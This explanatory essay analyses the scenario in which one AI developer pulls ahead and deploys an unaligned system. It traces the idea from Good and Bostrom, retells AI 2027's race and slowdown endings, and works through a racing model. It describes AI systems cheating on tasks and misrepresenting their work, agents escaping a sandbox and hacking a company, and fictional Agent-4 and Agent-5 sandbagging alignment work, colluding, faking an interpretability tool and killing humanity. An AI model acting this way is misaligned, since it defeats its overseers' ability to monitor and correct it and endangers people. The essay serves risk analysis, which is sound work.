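# The scenario in which one AI developer pulls ahead and deploys an unaligned system

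## What the scenario claims, step by step

In one of the best-known accounts of how artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe, several companies race to build the most capable AI system. One of them uses its own AI systems to do its research, pulls ahead of the others, and deploys a highly autonomous system whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. People permanently lose the ability to correct or stop that system.

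The idea dates from the 1960s. For decades it interested mainly philosophers and futurists, but it now has a wider following. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat the scenario's central mechanism as a real possibility for the next few years and count loss of control over superhuman systems among the extreme risks. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), however, finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it still recommends that governments keep monitoring the factors that could contribute to them.

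The account rests on six claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. One is that a developer could end up with a system whose goals it never chose. Knowing how companies make these systems helps make sense of this claim, which sounds absurd to anyone who thinks of software as a list of instructions.

### Training, goals and agents

A modern AI model learns from examples, so programmers do not write it the way they write a spreadsheet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units in layers, whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

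Developers train the model in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through it for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones. Some rewards are based on people's preferences and others on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

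Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them directly into the weights. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. A model disposed to write correct code will score well, but so will one disposed to pass the tests by any means, as long as the tests don't catch the trick. The reward therefore doesn't favour the honest model, and nobody can yet confidently identify a model's goals from its weights. Developers also give the model written instructions, but whether it follows them depends on its training. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

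Here, a system has a "goal" if it reliably steers towards some outcome and tries another route when one fails. It need not feel or want anything. An unaligned system (many writers say "misaligned") is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend and would not accept.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, so that it can plan and act over many steps with little human help. If someone asks an agent to make some training code run faster, it may work for hours without anyone watching line by line. A company can deploy an agent to customers or only to its own staff. Outsiders know little about internal deployment, which is where AI systems would do AI research.

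### The six links

The scenario, stated as a chain, goes like this:

1. Competition leads developers to put less effort into safety.
2. AI systems automate AI research and speed it up.
3. One developer's lead over the others grows.
4. That developer's system is unaligned, and the developer deploys it anyway.
5. People lose oversight of the system.
6. Nobody can reverse the loss.

The claim about competition is that a developer with a rival close behind will test its systems less, or release them sooner, than it would have done alone. A fierce race alone does not establish this, since companies in a race may also spend heavily on safety for fear of lawsuits, regulators or angry customers. The claim is false if those pressures still keep developers careful as the stakes rise, or if rivals agree to slow down and can check that the others are doing so.

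In automated research, AI systems design, test and train better AI systems. Some of this is already happening. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code was above 80% in May 2026. The scenario also requires AI progress as a whole to speed up, because each improved system is a better researcher than the last. Several things could prevent this. Ideas get harder to find, experiments use up chips and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. If these obstacles fully offset the extra labour, companies get cheaper research but no great acceleration.

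How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. If both start to progress ten times faster, the same three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability is far wider. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all contest. The lead itself grows if the leader's better systems speed up its research more than its rivals' systems speed up theirs. It shrinks if rivals can copy the leader by hiring its staff, reading its published research, or training a weaker model on the outputs of its stronger one, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation as a cheap way to spread advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret.

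The scenario requires that the leading system have goals its developer would reject, and that the developer deploy it anyway, either because tests missed the problem or because managers saw warning signs and judged delay to be worse. Use inside the company counts as deployment. The scenario fails at this step if ordinary training produces the intended goals, or if the developer finds the fault and keeps the system switched off.

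Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. People can lose this ability even if the system never escapes. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who no longer do the research themselves lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. A company could use other AI systems to monitor the work, which would preserve human oversight if the monitors were reliable, but nobody has yet shown how to make them reliable.

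The earlier steps could all happen and the harm could still be serious but temporary. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each assigned to complete tests of hacking skill in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That failure of oversight ended. The scenario's last claim is that some such failure will not end, because nobody can shut the system down, go back to an earlier version or retake the computers it runs on. This might happen through AI research, because an unaligned system that builds its successors could corrupt all of them. Ord raises this danger, as do Chan and colleagues.

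### From Good to the recent scenarios

The argument about machines that build better machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

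He wrote that the survival of man depended on the early construction of such a machine, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity*. The later literature on AI risk is largely about that condition.

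Good does not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. A machine that needs ten years to design a successor one per cent better fits his premises well enough, but it would not produce an intelligence explosion. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, the economist Robin Hanson made the related point that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that the bursts of mutual improvement that sometimes follow usually run out quickly.

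Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, tried to supply what was missing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that roughly matches human beings to AI far beyond them, a passage now generally known as take-off. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, her summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three categories. A slow take-off takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Behind them is a simple equation:

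rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise, at first because a human-level machine would attract money and people, and later because the machine would do most of the work of improving itself, a stage that begins at what he called "crossover". He expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely, without ruling out a slow one.

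Grace laid the argument out in ten steps and was not persuaded. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level machine might quickly become much more capable by reading the whole internet or running on much more hardware. Grace replied that its developers would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. She has turned out to be right about the reading, at least, because developers now train their models on text from across the internet from the start.

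Bostrom added to Good's argument an answer to who ends up in charge. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reports from Bostrom's next chapter that leading projects in the past have been ahead of their followers by a few months to a few years. How much such a lead matters depends on which of the three take-off speeds occurs. If take-off lasts days, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts and may hold a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to dominate the world. If it lasts decades, a one-year lead means little, and many projects go through take-off together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

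He then argued that an intelligent system will not necessarily have good goals. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, breaks this argument into two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the second is that a wide range of final goals give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Most of the scenario was then in place: an explosion, a single dominant project, and a machine with goals nobody chose. The critical paper *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates the argument as numbered propositions and devotes much of its analysis to recalcitrance, on which the speed of the explosion depends.

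Brundage also records two objections from the time. Hanson held that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many different mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, suspected that growing complexity might one day stall AI research. Eleven years later, Bengio co-wrote the Chan et al. paper, which urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

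Since 2022, writers have replaced Bostrom's abstract machine with systems that fictional companies build using existing training methods. That year, Ajeya Cotra argued that those methods would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, tells the story of a race month by month. Bostrom thought a small team might succeed by combining others' published insights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so the newer stories are about a few very large companies.

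Sceptics reply that the central event, an intelligence explosion, has never occurred. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says it is still the elegant theoretical possibility it was in 1965, after sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars. The sceptics are right that it hasn't happened, and Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would trigger one. But the reply is weaker than it was in 2025, because AI systems now do much more of the research and a process with a threshold would look unremarkable until it reached that threshold.

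### Where the scenario ends and others begin

Three other catastrophes are easy to confuse with this one.

In a related scenario, a person or small group seizes power with the help of an AI system that obeys them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether people are expected to keep control of the system. Experts who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else assume that its operators will stay in control of it, while those who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment assume that they won't.

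Humans might also lose influence gradually. Many AI systems, belonging to many owners, would take over jobs, then management, then much of government, until people no longer decided anything important. Amadori and colleagues group this with a sudden takeover by a single system because people lose control in both. But the mechanism is quite different. It doesn't require a developer to lead or win a race, or a sharp acceleration, and each step may be one that somebody freely chose.

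Lastly, weak systems can cause accidents. A faulty AI tool in a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and its makers may well have rushed, but engineers can switch it off and repair it. Bengio and colleagues rightly treat such reliability failures separately from loss of control, since the remedies have little in common.

Two hard cases show where the scenario's boundary lies. In the first, a developer races, automates its research and leaves its rivals far behind, and its system then faithfully carries out the orders of the five people who run the company. For the rest of humanity this could be as bad as anything in the scenario, but the system is not unaligned, because it pursues the goals its developer intended and the five can still correct or stop it. Better alignment methods would not help, and might even make the system serve the five more reliably. The second case is less clear,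 because one executive has secretly trained the system to obey him alone, which the company as a whole never intended. A useful test is to count a case as a seizure of power if any human being can still stop the system.

If two developers stay level and each deploys an unaligned system, this scenario does not occur, because neither developer's lead grows. People may still lose control. Two systems that nobody can stop are no better than one, and a contest between them would not necessarily return any power to people. It might give people a chance if each developer could use its own system to expose the other's, but that depends on systems whose goals neither developer chose. Loss of control therefore does not require a growing lead, though such a lead would leave people with no comparable system elsewhere to turn to for help. Evidence against a growing lead counts heavily against this scenario,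 but much less against loss of control in general.

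## The race ending of AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known telling of the scenario. It is a dated story that follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from 2025 until people lose control of the world, with figures for how many copies of each AI system are at work and how fast they think. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's drafts to make them more engaging.

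AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, an AI system kills everyone in 2030, while in the slowdown ending people stay in control. The group wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

The race ending shows what each of the six links might look like in practice. Because it is a story, it has to specify details that an abstract argument can leave open, such as who votes for what. These details make the scenario seem more likely, although each one makes it less likely that events will go exactly that way. AI 2027 acknowledges this and compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war.

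### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The Chinese government directs most of the country's new AI chips to DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its systems primarily to do AI research.

The story measures the resulting speed-up with the progress multiplier, which is defined in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the story's research supplements. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into ability. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI help. *Takeoff Forecast* attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to extra computing power. Since AI help doesn't make chips arrive any faster, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

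| Date | System | Copies and speed | Progress multiplier | DeepCent's lag | What the overseers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Agent-1 | No figure | 1.5 early in the year | About 6 months | It flatters researchers and has hidden failures in staged tests |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | Thousands of copies | 3 | No figure; China steals the weights in February | It could probably escape and copy itself, but nobody knows whether it would want to |
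| March–April 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed | 4 | No figure | It lies less as training goes on, or has learned to lie better |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 copies | 10 | No figure | Researchers work in shifts just to keep up with the results |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | No new figure | 25 | 2 months | OpenBrain tells the President that its systems are fully obedient |
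| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | About 50 | 2 months | Several signs suggest that it is working against them, but there is no proof |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed | 70 | 2 months | The same signs, now in the newspapers |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 copies | 250 | 3 months | Only the evidence that Agent-5 arranges for them to see |
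| December 2027 | Agent-5 | About 100 times human speed | 2,000 | No figure | Everything appears to be going well |

The October multiplier comes from the slowdown ending, and the last two come from the milestone chart in *AI 2027*'s own summary.

The enormous workforce speeds up research surprisingly little at first. In March 2027 AI takes over coding completely, which is the decisive step in automating AI research (link 2), yet the multiplier only rises to 4. Research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running, which Agent-3 has not mastered, and the experiments take time on a limited stock of chips. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at choosing experiments too.

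Two fictional breakthroughs produce Agent-3. The first is a training loop in which the system spends a lot of time and computing power on a problem, and OpenBrain then trains a new version to reach the same answer quickly. The second, which matters more for safety, changes how the system reasons. Today's models reason largely by writing text, which people can read. Agent-3 instead feeds long lists of numbers back into itself. These can hold more than a thousand times as much information as written text, but its overseers can't read them. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the first automated researchers still think mostly in honest English, people will notice faults much more easily and the story will become "importantly different and more optimistic."

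OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks from six months to two because Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and then grows to three, yet the capability gap widens. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 amount to nine months of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. Between June and August 2027, as the multiplier climbs from 10 to 25, two months amount to between 20 and 50. So the claim that one developer's lead grows (link 3) is true in the story mainly in the sense that each month of lead represents more progress. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind and are still only about six months behind in July 2027.

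### How Agent-4 comes to have the wrong goals

OpenBrain trains its systems on the Spec, a document that sets out the goals and rules it wants them to adopt. Like real developers, it can't check whether the systems have adopted them.

Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part rewards honesty, which OpenBrain can check on only a narrow range of questions. Agent-4 ends up with the goals that scored best, roughly to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profits and puts up with regulations.

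Unlike Agent-3, which was also unaligned, Agent-4 plots against OpenBrain. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

AI 2027 tells this ending with more certainty than its notes support. The notes include the possibility that Agent-4 would care about human welfare at least to some extent, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider quite plausible. That possibility deserves more than a note, because the deaths in 2030 depend on a system that doesn't care about people at all.

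### The vote on Agent-4

The trouble comes to light when Agent-3, whose job is to test Agent-4, adds random noise to some copies of it and they get better at certain alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a system worse, so a natural explanation is that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to fail on purpose and the noise interfered with this.

Meanwhile OpenBrain's probes, detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour, keep signalling that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team has also built some deliberately unaligned models to practise on, and its standard methods can't reliably correct or even detect them.

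This evidence doesn't prove that Agent-4 is unaligned. The probes often raise false alarms, and the practice models show only that OpenBrain would probably miss a scheming system if it had one. Agent-4's defenders also argue that even an unaligned system could do little harm on secure computers while Agent-3 checks every line of its code, but this argument is weak because Agent-4 is much more capable than Agent-3 and already runs the company's cybersecurity.

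In September the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a less capable system that people can understand. The leaders are interested but hesitate, because DeepCent is two months behind. Few people know enough to join the argument. According to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the inner circle at the start of the year consists of 50 government officials and 200 OpenBrain staff, ten of whom work on alignment.

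Then someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The leak causes a public backlash, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, which fears both Agent-4 and OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be unaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. They argue that to slow down and stay ahead, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and they consider both far-fetched. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more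 safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In this vote, fear of a rival outweighs the safety team's advice (link 1), and the developer goes on using a system that is in fact unaligned (link 4). The race is the main reason for the decision, since without DeepCent close behind, a few months' delay to settle the question would have done OpenBrain little harm. Self-interest also plays a part. *AI 2027* notes in its summary that the people making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if research slows down.

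AI 2027 is optimistic in having the overseers catch Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like it, in which case there would be no warning to vote on.

### How people lose control

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. In November, Agent-4 completes Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Older systems still monitor the work, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, which designed much of the monitoring. Agent-5 also supplies a fake tool for reading the thoughts of AI systems, which gives correct results in every test and then reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. People can read all the code but can't understand it. Almost nobody notices that they have lost oversight (link 5).

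People keep giving Agent-5 more to do, so it doesn't need to escape from its data centre. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. By December, senior officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. It could attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

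Agent-5 then makes the loss permanent (link 6), largely by physical means. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's system makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

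In 2029 the two countries make peace on terms that their AI systems proposed. Each replaces its old system with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It supposedly wants both nations to flourish, but it serves the two unaligned systems that designed it, and people have no rival system left to turn to. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

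This ending fits badly with the idea of a single dominant system, because Agent-5 makes a deal with DeepCent's system instead of crushing it, and both get part of what they want. OpenBrain's lead matters more in November, when it gives the President a reason to refuse a treaty. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind.

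Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story that ends similarly but puts less emphasis on a race in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains a system named Sable, which develops goals of its own and hides them. Unlike Agent-4, Sable gets copies of itself out of the company. It secretly gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. The disaster doesn't depend on a committee overruling a warning for fear of a rival, as it does in AI 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training methods that nobody knows how to use to give an AI the intended goals, so they think a careful company with no competitors would probably fail too. If they are right, ending the race would help mainly by giving researchers more time.

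### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee has the same evidence but votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and the members' own fears.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts directly, so they have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another. OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and was hiding the method so that it could use it on Agent-5, and shuts Agent-4 down.

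(In their summary of *AI 2027*, the authors place the discovery of these lies before the vote. That would make the majority for racing look a good deal more reckless than it does in the full story, where the committee has only circumstantial evidence.)

OpenBrain next builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Its multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still unaligned, but people can see what it is thinking and would notice a plot. Switching to it slows OpenBrain down, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The President has meanwhile used emergency powers to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share, and it slowly pulls ahead again.

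In the slowdown ending, people choose to stop trusting Agent-4 even though the evidence against it is ambiguous. They also let outsiders in, accept a weaker system that they can read, and pool the country's chips so that China can't overtake them. The remaining difference from the race ending is luck. By January 2028 the researchers have found a training method that produces the intended goals, and by April they have Safer-4, a superintelligence that is apparently aligned. *AI 2027* concedes that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and it recommends neither branch.

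The caution doesn't last either. By April some of the alignment researchers are begging for more time, but OpenBrain presses on because DeepCent is close behind. From then on, the ending depends on what a small committee does, because it could use Safer-4 to take over the world. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

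### Which numbers have a model behind them

Five supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, take-off, the goals of AI systems, and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". This is partly true. The computing power supplement gives the numbers of AI copies and their speeds, the take-off supplement gives the multipliers and the dates of later milestones, and the timelines supplement contains the case for a superhuman coder in early 2027.

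AI 2027 has no comparable calculation behind its politics. The leak, the 6–4 vote, the refused treaty and Agent-4 getting caught are narrative choices, although the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the take-off supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. For each later step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or more computing power. They then shorten these estimates with a speed-up multiplier that rises as the AI systems improve.

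| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed to be March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no time is needed |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
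| Superintelligence at every mental task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

The step from the second milestone to the third would take 19 years at the human pace. At 25 times that pace it would take about nine months, and at 250 times that pace, less than one month. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, so the median estimate is about four months.

The forecast's arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are mostly guesses. One estimate has an 80% interval running from two and a half years to a million years, which is so wide because nobody knows the answer. A disclaimer added in December 2025 states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The story also differs from its supplement in places. It gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 4 instead of 5, and superintelligence arrives four months before the supplement's median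 date.

When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was the single most likely year in its forecasts, but the medians were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### The dispute over the timelines model

*Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best human engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the supplement's methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

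In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. His main target was the assumption, which the authors used in part of their simulations, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *d*, infinitely many doublings take

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it started. The starting point also has little effect on when a system reaches a finite goal. If one system needs 12 more doublings to become a superhuman coder and a much weaker one needs 24, the first gets there in about 29 months and the second in about 37. The second system's horizon is roughly 4,000 times shorter at the start, but it reaches the goal only eight months later. With a constant doubling time of four months, it would get there four years later.

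This is a serious objection, because the assumption largely determines the answer and the measurements have little effect on it. titotal also complained that the curve shown to the public did not come from the model. Lifland replied that some acceleration is reasonable, since a system able to do any task a person can do would have no upper limit on its horizon. That is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when, or support the figure of 10%.

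In July 2025 the AI Futures Project reported corrections that pushed the median back by a year and a half but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. In December it replaced the public graph in *AI 2027*, acknowledging a mistake in how it had generated the original curve. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new model published the same month, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The argument about the curve has continued, and AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario with Lifland, still discussed when time horizons go infinite.

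The critique weakens the rest of the story less. If the superhuman coder arrives in 2031 instead of 2027, companies and governments have four more years to prepare, but the same six links could still follow.

### The record so far

In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded its predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. The team revised this to "more like 75%" in July and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At a steady 65%, it would arrive in early 2028, and at 70 to 90%, between about June and December 2027.

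This is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but it covers the easier part. AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and it warns that its uncertainty increases substantially after that. The grades therefore show that the trends have roughly held, but they provide very little evidence about whether a committee would overrule its safety team or whether a system like Agent-4 would plot against its makers.

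Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI 2027 team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, which they would prefer to either ending. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals and caution lasts about six months.

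## Whether competition makes developers cut safety

In *AI 2027*, a committee keeps Agent-4 running largely because a rival is two months behind. The scenario's first claim is that real developers would respond to a close rival in much the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model. The model leaves out nearly everything about real companies but shows what the claim depends on.

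### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its system first. That team's safety level is also the probability that the system works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

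A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level of *s*. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Alternatively, the follower can overtake by taking fewer precautions. It has to make up the gap *d*, so it needs a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and its average payoff is then about *s* − *d*. Overtaking pays if

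*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader can't take more care than *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Taking less would only add risk, since the leader would win anyway. So it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The follower would get 0.2 whether it held back or overtook, so it has no reason to overtake. If the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

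The more capable team always wins here, so the danger comes entirely from what the follower would do if the leader were more careful. In the 60% case, the leader gets 0.4 on average and the follower 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if both took full precautions. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8. The leader therefore can't rely much on the follower's promise to be careful unless it can check that the follower is keeping it.

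### More enmity, more teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out the average risk when capabilities vary at random. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
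| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity or more teams makes every case in the table worse. When nobody knows anyone's capability, for example, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly bears the added risk only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more teams. Its chance of overtaking another team by making that cut stays the same, so it cuts more.

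Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability varies so much that cutting safety gains little. With capabilities spread between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

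Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close. But they go too far in their abstract when they state that danger keeps rising as teams learn more. At an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still win.

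The 2013 paper described real teams as close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true today, because developers publish their results on shared tests and can try each other's products. For released systems, the bottom row of the table is therefore probably the most realistic. Developers know much less about what their rivals are using internally.

The range of capabilities also matters a great deal. When capability hardly varies, the teams take no precautions, because even a slight cut in safety could decide the race. When it varies widely, cutting safety rarely changes who wins. A real company's position depends on its chips, staff and data. If safety work uses only a small part of these, a company that abandoned it would gain little on its competitors, and the model would predict much less danger than the table shows.

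### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, work on safety slows a developer down. This assumption is partly true, because staff and chips used for safety can't be used to make systems more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning superhuman systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. They also point out that safety research needs time. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer won't stop when a system turns out to be dangerous.

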